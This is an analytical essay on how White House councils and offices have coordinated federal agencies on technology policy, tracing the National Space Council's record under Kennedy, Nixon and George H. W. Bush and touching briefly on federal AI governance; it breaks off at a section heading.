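# White House Coordination of Technology Policy: Which Bodies Steered the Agencies, and What Their Records Imply for Frontier AI Safety

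## How the White House coordinates agencies, and how to tell whether it worked

White House coordination of technology policy is the effort to make separate federal agencies follow one policy in a field such as space, computing or artificial intelligence (AI). Since 1958, US presidents have given this job to a changing set of cabinet-level councils, small expert offices in or near the White House, temporary task forces, and single officials whom the press calls "czars". These bodies usually run no programmes of their own and instead try to influence the agencies that do. Some changed what departments did, others had little practical effect, and some ended up serving one agency or one industry. Their record also provides most of the available evidence on how a body might coordinate policy across administrations on the safety of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given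 time.

### Why one technology belongs to many departments

No single official controls American space capabilities. *Is creating a National Space Council the best choice?*, a Space Review essay from the 2016–17 presidential transition, describes how responsibility is divided. The Defense Department, NASA, the weather agency NOAA and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs spy satellites, control the main government systems. The State Department oversees export rules for space technology, while the Departments of Commerce and Transportation and the Federal Communications Commission regulate private operators. Each agency has its own supporters outside government, and none has much reason to plan for the others.

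AI has spread even further across the government, because agencies use it themselves as well as fund it and set standards for it. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, identified 94 current government-wide AI requirements as of July 2025. The Commerce Department supports technical standards, the National Science Foundation funds research institutes, the General Services Administration helps agencies buy AI systems, and agencies across the government must keep inventories of their own AI uses. The number of coordinating bodies has grown too, and GAO counted ten executive-branch groups that help oversee or advise on this work.

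*Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, by the law professors Freeman and Rossi (2012), gives several reasons why Congress divides authority in this way. Congressional committees want the agencies they oversee to get a share of any new power. In 2009, for instance, the chair of the House Agriculture Committee insisted that the Agriculture Department, rather than the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), certify farm projects under a climate bill. Lawmakers who disagree may also give a job to two agencies with opposite leanings, expecting a result somewhere in between. Sometimes they want the expertise of both agencies, or want to make lobbying harder by forcing lobbyists to win over two regulators. Other overlaps are accidental. A 2007 Supreme Court ruling, for example, gave the EPA authority over greenhouse gases, creating a potential overlap with the agency that regulates vehicle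 fuel economy.

Freeman and Rossi expect committees to resist a coordinator who undoes a division they made on purpose, but perhaps to welcome help with a division that nobody intended.

Congress gives most legal powers to department heads, who need Senate confirmation and answer to its committees. It has been warier of giving power to people close to the president. *The Executive Office of the President* (Relyea, 2008) recounts that during the Second World War, Congress worried that the director of the Office of War Mobilization was becoming too powerful. Congress replaced the office with a new one, gave its director a two-year term, required Senate confirmation and defined the director's authority in law.

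The U.S. Code's *General authorization to delegate functions; publication of delegations* allows a president to give an agency head or another Senate-confirmed official a function that the law assigns to the president. The U.S. Code's *Scope of delegation of functions* (2024) preserves any inherent right to delegate that a president may have beyond that. Both provisions cover only the president's own functions. A power that Congress gave to the Secretary of Commerce stays with the secretary, so a White House aide who wants it used has to persuade the secretary, or persuade the president to press the secretary.

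### The Executive Office and the three legal bases

Most coordinating bodies sit in the Executive Office of the President (EOP), the group of offices that serve the president directly. Franklin Roosevelt first tried an Executive Council in 1933, which brought together 24 officials every week, including the whole cabinet, with one professional staff member to support them. It proved too cumbersome. Roosevelt eventually made a similar complaint about its successor, where he found himself making speeches when he wanted advice. A committee under the administrator Louis Brownlow then proposed a handful of presidential aides with "no power to make decisions or issue instructions in their own right". Congress granted reorganization powers in April 1939, and Roosevelt created the EOP that summer. By Relyea's count, it had between nine and 15 main units at the end of each presidency from Truman to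 Clinton. Relyea thinks a unit's survival depends largely on its usefulness to the president, which can include coordinating agencies, providing a national symbol or providing jobs for supporters.

The largest unit in the Executive Office of the President (EOP) is the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), founded in 1921 as the Bureau of the Budget. OMB prepares the president's budget proposal, reviews draft regulations and checks what agencies tell Congress. Riccard, Brass and Schwemle (2023), in *Office of Management and Budget (OMB)*, put its core staff at 448 full-time equivalents in fiscal year 2022, nearly half of them in the offices that examine agencies' programmes and spending requests. No other coordinating body in the EOP is nearly as involved in agency business.

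As Blevins (2023) describes in *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)*, the White House science apparatus includes bodies and roles that rest on a statute, an executive order or a personal appointment. Congress created OSTP by statute in 1976, after President Nixon had abolished the previous science office, so removing it takes another act of Congress or a reorganization power that Congress grants. President Clinton set up the National Science and Technology Council, a cabinet-level group, through a 1993 executive order, which any later president can revoke. An executive order is a president's written direction to the executive branch. Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders* that no statute grants a general power to issue one, but lawyers accept that power as inherent in the office.

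The president personally appoints the science adviser, whose formal title is Assistant to the President for Science and Technology, without a Senate vote. The U.S. Code's *Assistance and services for the President* allows a president to hire and pay White House Office staff without regard to the usual employment laws.

A statute secures an office, a director's post and a list of duties, while the personal title may bring more status and access. Congress cannot force a president to give the post and the title to the same person, and neither George W. Bush nor Donald Trump in his first term did so. A law can therefore keep an office in existence without ensuring that its director has access to the president. A body that a president creates alone still needs money from Congress. In 1981 a House committee refused the entire budget request of the Office of Policy Development, an EOP unit, because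 its officials would not testify about their funding. Congress restored the money soon afterwards, and according to Relyea the officials did not refuse to testify again.

### Five levers

A coordinating body with little legal power over agencies has to move them by other means, most obviously its access to the president. Freeman and Rossi argue that advisers without statutory authority can still get agencies to comply because agency officials believe, rightly or wrongly, that these advisers speak for the president. (Freeman was such an adviser, on energy and climate, in 2009 and 2010, so this is partly a practitioner's judgement.) Vedda (2016) reports in *National Space Council* that in 1989 a new space council, chaired by the vice president, won credit for saving the National Aerospace Plane within the council's first four months. The opposition to the plane had come from inside the agencies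 responsible for it.

Budget review is more formal. OMB sends out instructions, agencies submit requests, and OMB examiners prepare options for OMB and the White House to decide on. Agencies can appeal. OMB also controls the release of funds after Congress appropriates them. It releases money in instalments and can attach footnotes, which it treats as legally binding, that make funds available only after a specified event. In 2019 it used this control to withhold security assistance for Ukraine, and the Defense Department could not spend the funds on schedule. Smaller bodies mostly have to work through OMB to influence agency budgets. The OSTP director, for example, has a statutory duty to help OMB review research budgets, but OMB retains control of the review.

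In the interagency process, somebody also has to write the options paper, call the meeting, choose who attends and take the result to more senior officials. Controlling these steps is itself a source of influence. Vedda traces how the process worked for space under George W. Bush. A working group drafted, a committee of senior officials reviewed the draft, deputies and then agency heads signed off, and the national security adviser decided when and how the president would see the result. Under Reagan, officials from several agencies negotiated joint positions on space that the National Security Council could alter or discard before they reached the president. OMB has similar control over agencies' dealings with Congress. Riccard and colleagues describe how it clears testimony and draft bills, deciding which agencies' views to accept and which to discard. The process can be slow. The space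 policy that Bush signed in 2006 took three years, and for much of that time more than 20 people met every week.

Expert staff let a coordinating body question what agencies tell it. Under President Carter, the senior OSTP official for space also held a post on the National Security Council staff, which gave that official access to highly classified military and intelligence programmes. According to The Space Review, OSTP led the government in producing its first broad statements of national space policy since Eisenhower, which again gave civilian and military agencies a common text to work from. Staff borrowed from agencies are less effective. The 1989 space council had all but two of its staff on temporary assignment from agencies, and they brought their agencies' turf battles with them.

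The White House can also coordinate agencies through deadlines with public reporting. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI gave agencies dated tasks. GAO later checked 13 management and staffing tasks due by the end of March 2024 and found that agencies had fully met all of them, as Government Executive (2024) reported. In December 2023, GAO made 35 recommendations on AI to 19 agencies, which had carried out four by July 2025. The comparison is loose, since the tasks differ and GAO can only recommend, but it suggests that agencies pay more attention to a president's deadlines than to GAO's recommendations.

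### Steering, dormancy and capture

A coordinating body steers agencies when a decision traceable to it causes at least one of them to act differently than it otherwise would have. Holding meetings does not count, nor does publishing a strategy that agencies were already following.

A body is dormant when it exists in law or by order but has no staff, no leader or no meetings. Dormancy can last for decades. Congress created the Council of National Defense in 1916 to organise industry and transport for war. The council stopped work in 1921, and Roosevelt revived it briefly in 1940. Its legal authority still existed when Relyea wrote in 2008. The Office for Emergency Management, which dates from 1940, was also dormant but still legally authorised.

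Capture is the use of a coordinating body to serve one agency, White House faction or industry instead of the president's government-wide policy. A captured body may still steer agencies very effectively, so capture and steering need separate judgements. Freeman and Rossi suggest that splitting authority among agencies makes lobbying more expensive. If so, a strong White House coordinator may make lobbying cheaper again, and capture more likely, by giving lobbyists one office to visit.

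A White House body can pass every test of influence and still steer the government toward unwise policy. The hold on aid to Ukraine is about as clear a case of steering as the EOP offers, because OMB stopped a department from spending money it had. GAO concluded in January 2020 that the withholding was unlawful, and the episode led to a presidential impeachment.

### Three tests and the trouble with the evidence

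The same tests can apply to a space council in 1961 and an AI adviser in 2026:

1. A decision can be traced to the coordinating body, and not merely to the president or to an agency that was using its name.
2. An agency changed course, against its own earlier position or against plain inertia.
3. The change reached budgets, rules or operations.

It can be hard to trace a decision to the body that made it. In January 1960 the Eisenhower administration issued a 21-page space policy inside the government as a document of the National Aeronautics and Space Council, but Eisenhower had never given that council a staff, and the work went through the National Security Council. The recommendation to send Americans to the Moon came out of a review that the vice president ran in 1961 as chairman of the Space Council, but NASA and Defense Department staff wrote the memorandum without the council's only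 staff member. The recommendation counts as the council's only if the chairman's involvement is enough.

Showing that the White House changed an agency's course requires knowing what the agency wanted beforehand. Agencies often work together without White House pressure, so a joint policy may only record what they had already agreed on. A budget request that an agency had to withdraw is better evidence, as is a duty that it carried out after neglecting it for years. The 13 completed AI tasks are modest evidence by this standard. Agencies did what the order required, on time or close to it, but they were not known to oppose issuing guidance or recruiting staff.

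The main difficulty is separating a coordinating body's effect from the president's. A president who cares about a subject gives the body staff, access and a strong chair, but would probably have pressed the agencies even if the body had never existed. Kennedy asked for the 1961 review days after the Soviet Union put the first human in space, and he would have asked someone for it even without a council. Vedda makes sustained presidential interest a condition for a successful space council. That seems right, but it also means that councils succeeded mostly when they were least needed.

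No experiment can cleanly separate a White House body's influence from the president's. The most informative cases are those where a body moved an agency on a matter too small to hold a president's attention, or kept working under a later president who cared less. Periods when a president got results through another channel, as Eisenhower did, also help.

The record can also understate White House influence. An agency that expects to lose may change its proposal before anyone writes an objection, leaving nothing to trace. Riccard and colleagues note that Congress typically cannot see the deliberations in which OMB settles disputes between agencies over legislation. Even auditors can have trouble getting access. When GAO reviewed federal AI requirements in 2025, officials at OMB and OSTP declined to meet its staff, although OSTP sent written comments.

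## The first space council, 1958 to 1973

President Dwight Eisenhower did not ask for the National Aeronautics and Space Council. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, he proposed a civilian space agency, NASA, but no body to coordinate its work with the military's. Lyndon Johnson, then the Senate majority leader, wanted a White House board modelled on the National Security Council. The House preferred a committee of outsiders that would meet four times a year. Eisenhower thought Johnson's board would limit his freedom to run the White House. According to The Space Review's *A new space council?*, he agreed only after Johnson proposed that the president chair the board and define its scope.

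The founding statute, NASA's *National Aeronautics and Space Act of 1958 (Unamended)* (1958), allowed the council nine members: the president, the secretaries of state and defence, the heads of NASA and the Atomic Energy Commission, one more federal official and three private citizens. Congress made the president responsible for drawing up a single comprehensive space programme, assigning each major project to an agency and settling disputes between agencies. The council's only function was to advise him on those duties.

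Eisenhower hardly used the Space Council. He never appointed an executive secretary to head its staff, and borrowed an acting one from NASA. When space issues came up, he took them to the National Security Council, invited NASA's administrator and, as The Space Review describes, declared the meeting a Space Council meeting. On January 14, 1960, he asked Congress to abolish the council in his *Special Message to the Congress Recommending Amendments* (Eisenhower, 1960). The administration's national space policy, which carried the council's name, was dated twelve days later, according to Logsdon in *The Evolution of U.S. Space Policy and Plans*.

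Eisenhower rejected Congress's assumption that one programme could cover both civilian and military space. He thought no such programme existed or ever could. In his view, the Pentagon's satellites belonged to the defence programme, and NASA should plan its own work. Because he still saw some overlap, he wanted the president to assign each new launch vehicle to one agency or the other and to keep ruling on disputes they could not settle themselves, but he did not think he needed a council for that.

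NASA and the House supported him. Johnson, by then John F. Kennedy's running mate, stopped the change in the Senate, arguing that the next president might see things differently.

### The vice president takes the chair

Richard Neustadt, a scholar of the presidency, advised Kennedy to keep the space council but make it smaller, with no outsiders and with the vice president in charge. On April 10, 1961, Kennedy told Congress that he meant to make the council "an active and useful instrumentality" (*Letter to the President of the Senate*, 1961). The amendment restructuring the council became law on April 25. It replaced the president with the vice president and removed the four appointed seats, leaving five members, according to a JFK Library summary.

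The amendment also widened the council's remit from cooperation between NASA and the Pentagon to cooperation among all agencies. But the council was now to assist the president "as he may request", a phrase that the Congressional Research Service's *The National Space Council* (2016) singles out. James Webb, the new NASA administrator, wanted a stronger safeguard because he worried that Johnson would try to run the civilian space programme from the council. According to NASA's former general counsel, Webb got Kennedy to promise that the president would control the council's agenda.

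### April and May 1961

On April 12, two days after Kennedy's letter, the Soviet Union launched Yuri Gagarin, the first human in space. Within days, according to Logsdon, Kennedy had decided to enter the space race and try to win it. On April 20, in *Memorandum for Vice President* (1961), Kennedy asked Johnson "as Chairman of the Space Council" to survey the country's position. Johnson did not yet hold that post, because the law made the president chairman until April 25.

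Kennedy put five sets of questions to him:

1. Could the United States beat the Soviets with a laboratory in space, a trip around the Moon, an unmanned landing, or a manned landing and return? Was there any other project with dramatic results that it could win?
2. How much more would it cost?
3. Was work going on 24 hours a day, and if not, why not?
4. Which kinds of propulsion should the large rockets use?
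5. Was the country making its maximum effort and getting the results it needed?

None of these was really about coordinating agencies. Kennedy wanted a race that the United States could win, which limited the possible answers before anyone started work.

Edward Welsh, the executive secretary and a former congressional aide, was the council's only staff member. He and Johnson consulted the leaders of NASA and the Pentagon, an Air Force general, an admiral, the president's science adviser and officials from the Bureau of the Budget. They also consulted three businessmen, from a construction firm, an electricity company and the broadcaster CBS. Welsh drafted the reply, *Evaluation of Space Program* (Johnson, 1961), in eight days. In it, Johnson told Kennedy that the country was not making its maximum effort, and that with a strong effort it might conceivably be first to land people on the Moon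 and bring them back, by 1966 or 1967. NASA put the cost at about $500 million extra in the first year and an average of $1 billion a year over ten years.

Wernher von Braun, NASA's leading rocket engineer, gave the best technical reason for choosing the landing. A manned landing needed a rocket about ten times as powerful as the Soviets' existing one, so the Soviets would also have to start almost from the beginning, whereas they could put up a space laboratory that same year.

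On May 3 Johnson brought the participants together with the two senior members of the Senate space committee. Webb was the most hesitant. He said that NASA would need $1.7 billion in the first year and $4.4 billion in the third for a landing in 1967, and he wanted a long-term commitment from Congress before starting a program that Congress might later stop funding. His deputy thought it would take a month to produce figures that would satisfy the Bureau of the Budget. Johnson complained that Congress might have gone home by then. He said he would wait "for people to get guts enough to make solid recommendations", but he asked most of those present for a short paper by Monday.

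Alan Shepard became the first American in space on Friday, May 5, 1961. Johnson learned the same day that he would be leaving for Southeast Asia the following week, and asked NASA and the Pentagon for a joint recommendation before he went. Their officials wrote it at the Pentagon over the weekend, with help from the Bureau of the Budget, and Webb and Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, signed it on May 8. It proposed a manned lunar landing before the end of the decade and an extra $626 million for the coming fiscal year, $549 million of it for NASA. Webb and McNamara argued that national prestige was reason enough for a space project, whereas Eisenhower had insisted on some scientific, military or technological value. Johnson forwarded the recommendation unchanged on the day they signed it. Kennedy accepted it on May 10 and announced the goal to Congress on May 25.

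### Johnson's work or the council's?

In that speech, *Special Message to the Congress on Urgent National Needs*, Kennedy (1961) credited the advice of the vice president, "who is Chairman of the National Space Council". The Congressional Research Service credits the council itself with preparing the memorandum that proposed the lunar goal. That seems to overstate the council's role, since agency officials wrote the memorandum. The notes of the May 3 discussion are headed "Vice President's Ad Hoc Meeting". Logsdon places the review under the council's auspices but describes no session at which the five members settled on the Moon.

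The decision can therefore be traced to Johnson, acting on a personal commission from Kennedy. The council gave him a title and one capable assistant. The title may have helped when he assured senators that the president would stand behind the council's recommendations.

It is harder to judge whether an agency changed course. NASA already wanted to go to the Moon. Its 1959 plan put a landing sometime after 1970, but Eisenhower had refused to approve it. On May 3 Webb said he would probably favour a landing in 1967, and Johnson pointed out that Webb had recommended the same thing two weeks earlier. So Johnson did not change NASA's goal, but he hurried its leaders into a recommendation they had wanted another month to prepare. Shepard's success must have helped. The main change of course was in the White House, which had refused most of NASA's $308 million request only weeks before.

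The effect on budgets is beyond dispute. Congress authorised $1.78 billion for NASA for fiscal year 1962 and $5.35 billion for fiscal year 1964.

### Welsh's staff

The council soon acquired a small staff. Its best claim to have steered anything without Johnson's personal commission is in communications satellites. Welsh (1984) recalled in *Interview with Edward C. Welsh* that policy was in confusion when Kennedy took office and that the agencies were not cooperating. Webb had described a similar situation at the May 3 meeting. NASA was weighing seven bids for an experimental satellite, the telephone company AT&T intended to go ahead whether it won or not, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was holding its own hearings, and the military had requirements too.

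Congress settled the matter with the Communications Satellite Act of 1962, which created a private company, Comsat, under FCC regulation, with NASA advising on technical questions and the president coordinating the agencies. The Space Review says that the council "apparently played an important role" in drafting the law. A case like this would be the strongest evidence of the council's influence, since the subject was technical and much less pressing for Kennedy than the Moon. The law certainly affected operations, but the evidence for the council's part in it is thin, and it is unclear whether any agency gave up a position because of Welsh's staff.

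Their other large project, a national space policy that they spent much of 1962 drafting, fell apart when Webb opposed it. Webb disliked having the council between himself and the president, and he did not need the council. That November, the head of the Apollo lunar programme was pressing for a faster schedule. Webb met with Kennedy and argued against spending more money to speed it up, and Kennedy agreed. The council has no part in Logsdon's account of the dispute.

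Kennedy turned to the council in April 1963, when scientists and others were attacking the cost of the space programme. Five weeks later, Johnson reported that every member supported the existing policy. This may have given Kennedy some political cover, but two of those members ran NASA and the Pentagon, and neither agency had to change anything. There is also no sign that the council's staff influenced military or intelligence satellites, which were half the reason for having a council.

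Johnson had founded the council, but he made little use of it after becoming president that November. In January 1964 he asked NASA directly what should follow Apollo. NASA sent back a long list of possible missions without ranking them, and setting such priorities is roughly what a coordinating body is for. Johnson set up special interagency groups for other questions. Hubert Humphrey, who became the council's chair in 1965, tried to use it to link space to foreign policy, with little apparent effect.

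Welsh stayed on, but mostly supplied information. In May 1965, for example, *Memorandum from Edward C. Welsh to President Lyndon B. Johnson* (Welsh, 1965) reported that an astronaut would try a spacewalk the following week. By then the important arguments were about money. When the Bureau of the Budget set limits in 1966 that Webb thought would dismantle what NASA had built, he wrote directly to Johnson. The council had no control over budgets and no special access to the president, so neither side had much reason to involve it.

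### The Space Task Group

Richard Nixon took office in January 1969, six months before the first Moon landing, with no approved plan for what would come after it. Welsh had left with Johnson, and the council had no dedicated staff. In February Nixon asked Vice President Spiro Agnew, who chaired the council, to chair a separate Space Task Group. Its other members were the acting head of NASA, the defence secretary and the science adviser, whose office supplied the staff. The obvious reason for not using the council was its lack of staff. Membership may have been another reason, since the new group left out the State Department and the Atomic Energy Commission and included the science adviser, who had no seat on the council.

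NASA came close to capturing the new group. Agnew asked for an "Apollo for the seventies", and Thomas Paine, who ran NASA, had von Braun add a Mars expedition that would leave Earth in November 1981. Robert Seamans, the Air Force secretary, standing in for the defence secretary, thought it too early to approve even a space station. The budget director, who attended as an observer, opposed any ambitious programme. The members could not agree, so they decided to offer Nixon several options, three of which included both a space station and a trip to Mars. White House aides then made them take out anything he could not accept. The final report recommended Mars as a long-range goal but did not commit to a particular project or date.

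NASA did not get what it wanted. The budget announced in January 1970 cut the agency's funding by $402 million, and in March Nixon in effect rejected even the least ambitious option.

The council revived modestly under William Anders, an Apollo 8 astronaut who became its executive secretary in June 1969. He and his staff joined the White House debates over the space shuttle, but the council's members never met under Nixon, and the budget office and science adviser had more influence. In August 1971 Caspar Weinberger, the deputy director of OMB, wrote to Nixon that the cuts to NASA were going too far. "I agree with Cap," Nixon wrote on the memo. Logsdon counts Weinberger's view among the decisive reasons for the shuttle's approval in January 1972. OMB's staff, however, had fought the project for months without knowing about the exchange.

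### Abolition

Nixon abolished the council in 1973, along with the White House science office, using reorganization powers that Congress had granted. In the message printed with the United States Code's *Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1973* (1973), he gave three reasons: the Space Task Group's work had resolved the basic policy issues, the agencies had established the relationships they needed, and they could now coordinate policy themselves with help from some of the council's former staff. He expected closing the two offices to save more than $2 million a year. The House Committee on Government Operations observed that nobody could force a president to use an advisory body he did not want.

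The claim about basic policy was partly true. Nixon had approved the shuttle, so NASA had its main project for the decade. But the Space Task Group had left the choice to him, and NASA and the budget office then argued for more than two years before he decided on the shuttle. The issues did not stay resolved, and the Carter administration returned to them in its own space policy statements.

The claim about relationships between agencies is harder to test, because abolishing a council that had coordinated so little would not change much. For most of Gerald Ford's presidency, no White House unit had specific responsibility for space, and the agencies continued their work. But in 1982 Ronald Reagan set up an interagency group on space under his national security adviser, partly to get disputed questions to the president quickly, which was much the same job Congress had given the council in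 1958.

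## The space council under George H. W. Bush, 1989 to 1993

Congress remained dissatisfied with Reagan's interagency group. The Congressional Research Service lists complaints that the group was too secretive, too slow and too focused on military matters, and that senior officials sent deputies who had no authority to commit their agencies. A separate White House working group handled commercial space, and the two coordinated badly. Every year the committees that wrote NASA's authorisation bill pressed Reagan to bring back a space council. According to Vedda, he once vetoed the bill solely because it required one.

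In November 1988, Congress finally got the space council it had wanted, so late in Reagan's term that he would not have to work with it. George H. W. Bush, who had just been elected president, had promised to set one up.

### What Congress required and what Bush decided

The law behind the new council, a section of NASA's 1988 authorisation act, was much looser than the 1958 law. According to *Mars Wars* (Hogan, 2007), a history published by NASA, the law required the president to establish a National Space Council and to report to Congress by March 1, 1989 on its membership and functions. It also capped the staff at seven, including an executive secretary whom the president would appoint.

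Bush (1989) met the deadline with a list of ten members. He had added the treasury secretary and the science adviser by April 20, when *Executive Order 12675* (Bush, 1989) formally set up the council. A year later, *Executive Order 12712* (Bush, 1990) added the energy secretary. The vice president chaired the council and also set its agenda, a power that Webb had persuaded Kennedy not to give Johnson in 1961.

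The order directed the council to review space policy, make recommendations to the president, monitor how agencies carried out his policy and help resolve their disputes. Agencies had to tell the chairman about their current and planned space activities on request, and their heads had to make those activities conform to national policy. But Bush specified that the council "shall not interfere with existing lines of authority". NASA's administrator still ran NASA and answered to the president. The council could not give him orders or reallocate NASA's funds, though its members included the budget director, who had considerable influence over them.

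### Quayle, Albrecht and a quick start

Vice President Dan Quayle had paid little attention to space as a senator. He soon decided that the council's main job was to repair NASA, which he thought was living off its achievements of the 1960s. The White House chose Mark Albrecht as executive secretary. Albrecht was a Senate national security aide who had worked on missile defence as a Central Intelligence Agency analyst. He was not well known in civilian space circles. Quayle thought he could shake up NASA.

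The council began well. Landsat, a series of satellites that photograph the Earth's surface, was running out of operating funds, and The Space Review credits Albrecht with resolving the dispute over who should pay. This and the rescue of the aerospace plane are probably the best evidence in the council's record that it steered the agencies. Neither programme was important enough to occupy a president for long, so the council's own work likely mattered, although the surviving accounts do not explain which agency gave way or why.

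After that, one project took up most of the council's attention.

### A goal for the anniversary

In March 1989 NASA's departing administrator suggested that Bush use the twentieth anniversary of the first Moon landing, on July 20, to set a new direction in space. Albrecht took up the idea with Quayle and argued that a long-term goal for human spaceflight would give NASA a way to decide which of its existing programmes mattered. Richard Darman, the budget director, also liked the idea, but warned that the government could not afford another crash programme like Apollo.

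Over lunch on April 5, Bush told Quayle to plan for a July announcement. Bush had not yet signed the order creating the council, and Albrecht did not ask the new head of NASA, Richard Truly, whether the agency could return to the Moon by the end of the century until seven weeks after that lunch. Truly was a former astronaut who had got the space shuttle flying again after the *Challenger* disaster. As Albrecht remembered it, Truly's first reaction was "don't do it", because NASA could not handle it.

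Within a week Truly changed his mind and argued for something bigger, a permanent base on the Moon followed by people on Mars. A small team, mostly from NASA's Johnson Space Center in Houston, worked out a plan in secret. In mid-June NASA officials told Quayle that the plan would cost about $400 billion and that NASA's annual budget would have to double. Quayle was enthusiastic anyway. Congressional staff heard about the plan only in July and were unenthusiastic; one Senate aide asked the briefers whether they had lost their minds.

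The full council met on July 14 and endorsed the plan. Six days later Bush announced what became known as the Space Exploration Initiative, which called for a space station in the 1990s, then a return to the Moon, "back to stay", and then a journey to Mars. He gave no dates or costs, and asked the council to work out the money, people and timetable.

### The 90-Day Study

The council promptly let NASA do this work instead. Truly put Aaron Cohen, the director of the Johnson Space Center, in charge of a three-month study, and Albrecht told a magazine that the council would let the agencies decide how to reach the goal.

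Albrecht wanted choices, including a "Cadillac option" and a cheap one with more risk. Cohen later remembered being asked for several options, but not for options with very different costs. Albrecht had made the request only in conversation, so no document shows what he asked for. Council members warned Truly at two meetings that most of them wanted a different approach, but he continued with his own.

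NASA's report reached the council in November. It offered five "reference approaches", which were all versions of one plan built around the shuttle and the space station, with different dates and amounts of activity. The study team priced two of them for 1991 to 2025. The fuller version came to $541 billion, with $308 billion for the Moon and $233 billion for Mars. The other, with a smaller lunar outpost, came to $471 billion. Reserves for uncertainty made up nearly 55 per cent of the predicted spending. Either version would have raised NASA's budget from about $15 billion a year to $30 billion by 2000 and kept it there for another 25 years.

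Albrecht called the study "the biggest 'F' flunk, you could ever get in government". He said the council's staff felt betrayed and Quayle was furious. It is hard to see why the price shocked them so much, since NASA had given Quayle a figure of $400 billion in June. NASA's leaders had reasonably taken his silence for consent.

The White House had also raised the cost. Douglas O'Handley, then deputy director of NASA's exploration office, recalled that planners thought one of the seven crew members might not come back from Mars. The council's staff insisted on "seven out and seven back", which meant designing for a reliability of 99.9999 per cent. Hogan thinks this decision raised costs as much as anything NASA did.

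Truly and Cohen maintained that clever design would not make the programme much cheaper, and that if the White House wanted to save money, it should drop either the Moon base or Mars. Cohen later said that NASA should have tried harder to find out what its customer wanted, because the president's speech "was not what they really wanted".

### The council takes over

Albrecht had NASA leave the cost estimates out of the published report and looked for a competitor. He found one at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory, where a team under the physicist Lowell Wood claimed it could put people on Mars within ten years for $10 billion, using inflatable modules. When the council met on November 17 to hear NASA present its study, members found the Livermore plan on their chairs. A White House aide who attended said NASA's people were "absolutely furious".

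The Livermore figure was almost certainly too low, and the staff lost some credibility among space experts because of the council's interest in it. Even O'Handley, who had sympathised with the staff until then, said that anyone who took the plan seriously did not understand the risks of spaceflight. But the meeting ended NASA's monopoly on planning human exploration. In December Quayle ordered Truly to collect ideas from outside the agency, and asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to review NASA's study.

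That review, delivered around the start of March 1990, agreed with the White House that NASA had been too cautious about new technology and had offered too few real options. It also noted that nobody had settled how fast the programme should go, how large it should be or how much long-term support it would get, which were questions for the council.

Bush had signed his first written instructions for the initiative only on February 21, seven months after announcing it. They called for at least two significantly different plans, kept NASA as the main agency, brought in the Defense and Energy Departments and made the council responsible for coordination.

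### Congress refuses

The council and OMB together could now hold NASA back within the executive branch. NASA had wanted $450 million specifically for the initiative in fiscal year 1991, but OMB cut this to $188 million after seeing the 90-Day Study. Neither the council nor OMB could make Congress provide even the reduced amount.

On May 1, 1990, Bush and Quayle met congressional leaders at the White House solely to discuss space. Quayle assured them that he was asking only for research money, not a commitment to a new programme. Ten days later, Bush announced that Americans should land on Mars by 2019. He replied "Thirty years is a long time" when asked where the money would come from.

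The House Appropriations Committee voted in June to raise NASA's budget by $2.1 billion and to remove $329 million in items it tied to the initiative. The Senate made similar cuts, and the two chambers confirmed the cuts in October. The only money the initiative ever received was $21 million for studies.

In June, NASA discovered that the new Hubble Space Telescope had a flawed mirror, and then grounded the shuttles because of fuel leaks. Hogan argues that a cheaper plan might have survived, though some space experts believe the federal deficit doomed the initiative from the start. Congress increased NASA's funding that year, which gives Hogan's view some support. Senators explained that they would not begin a programme that might cost more than $500 billion without knowing how to pay for it. Richard Malow, the most influential House aide on NASA's budget, also complained that the White House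 had not consulted congressional leaders while drawing up the plan in the spring of 1989.

### The removal of Richard Truly

Quayle turned to NASA's management, and in July 1990 he proposed an outside commission on the agency's future. Truly wanted the commission to consider only how NASA should be organised after it had built the space station, and then asked Quayle to exclude the station and the Moon and Mars plans from its review. Quayle refused, but let the commission report through Truly to soothe his feelings.

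Norman Augustine, who ran the aerospace company Martin Marietta, chaired the commission. At a dinner at Quayle's house in December, he revealed that its members had ranked five priorities for NASA and put Mars last. Darman told them that listing something last was an invitation to eliminate it, and they agreed that evening to drop most of the ranking. Their report still put science first. It also recommended simplifying the station, relying less on the shuttle and going to Mars only as fast as the money allowed. Truly praised the report in general terms, then asked the administration to consider building another shuttle.

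In the autumn of 1991, Truly's deputy resigned, and Albrecht could find nobody willing to take the job while Truly remained. Three former NASA administrators told Quayle and Albrecht that Truly had to go. Quayle offered Truly any vacant ambassadorship if he would resign, but Truly declined. He declined again when the White House chief of staff asked, saying he wanted to hear it from the president. On February 10, 1992, Bush met him in the Oval Office, and after half an hour Truly agreed to resign.

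The council's chairman could not remove or replace the head of an agency, even with the chief of staff's help, but he could persuade the president to do so. Bush told Albrecht to find "the best NASA Administrator in history" in about 45 days. Albrecht's favourite was Daniel Goldin, a little-known manager at the aerospace company TRW who had once pitched a smaller, cheaper version of NASA's Earth-observing satellites. Goldin assured senators that he, not the council, would be in charge of NASA, and he took office on April 1.

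### Enforcer or rival manager?

Albrecht and Quayle believed they were carrying out the president's policy against an agency that did not want to change. NASA's leaders thought the council was trying to take over the civilian space programme. Senator Al Gore took their side when Truly left, and accused the council of insisting on running NASA from the vice president's office. John Logsdon, who served on Quayle's advisory board, called the staff "extremely activist" and wrote that senior NASA officials strongly resented its interventions in day-to-day management. Members of Congress, who had wanted a council for years, now suspected it of moving control of space policy into the White House, and some wanted the post of executive secretary to require Senate confirmation.

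The enforcement reading is weak for 1989 because there was little policy to enforce. Bush had publicly asked for a Moon base and a trip to Mars, and NASA planned both. The formal space policy Bush signed that November gave no guidance on how to achieve them. The enforcement reading is stronger from February 1990, when Truly had written instructions, and by 1992 Bush was willing to dismiss him in person. Even so, The Space Review reports that Bush was unhappy with the council for hastily pushing a plan that became a political liability. Bush said "I got set up" when asked about the 90-Day Study after he left office.

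Logsdon found no evidence that the council was similarly activist on national security space programmes. Keith Hall, an assistant secretary of the Air Force, told Congress in 1998 that the council had provided a forum for discussion but could not overcome the agencies' separate funding and legal responsibilities. The council had the most influence over NASA, whose administrator the president could replace without upsetting the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies.

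### A council with a law and no staff

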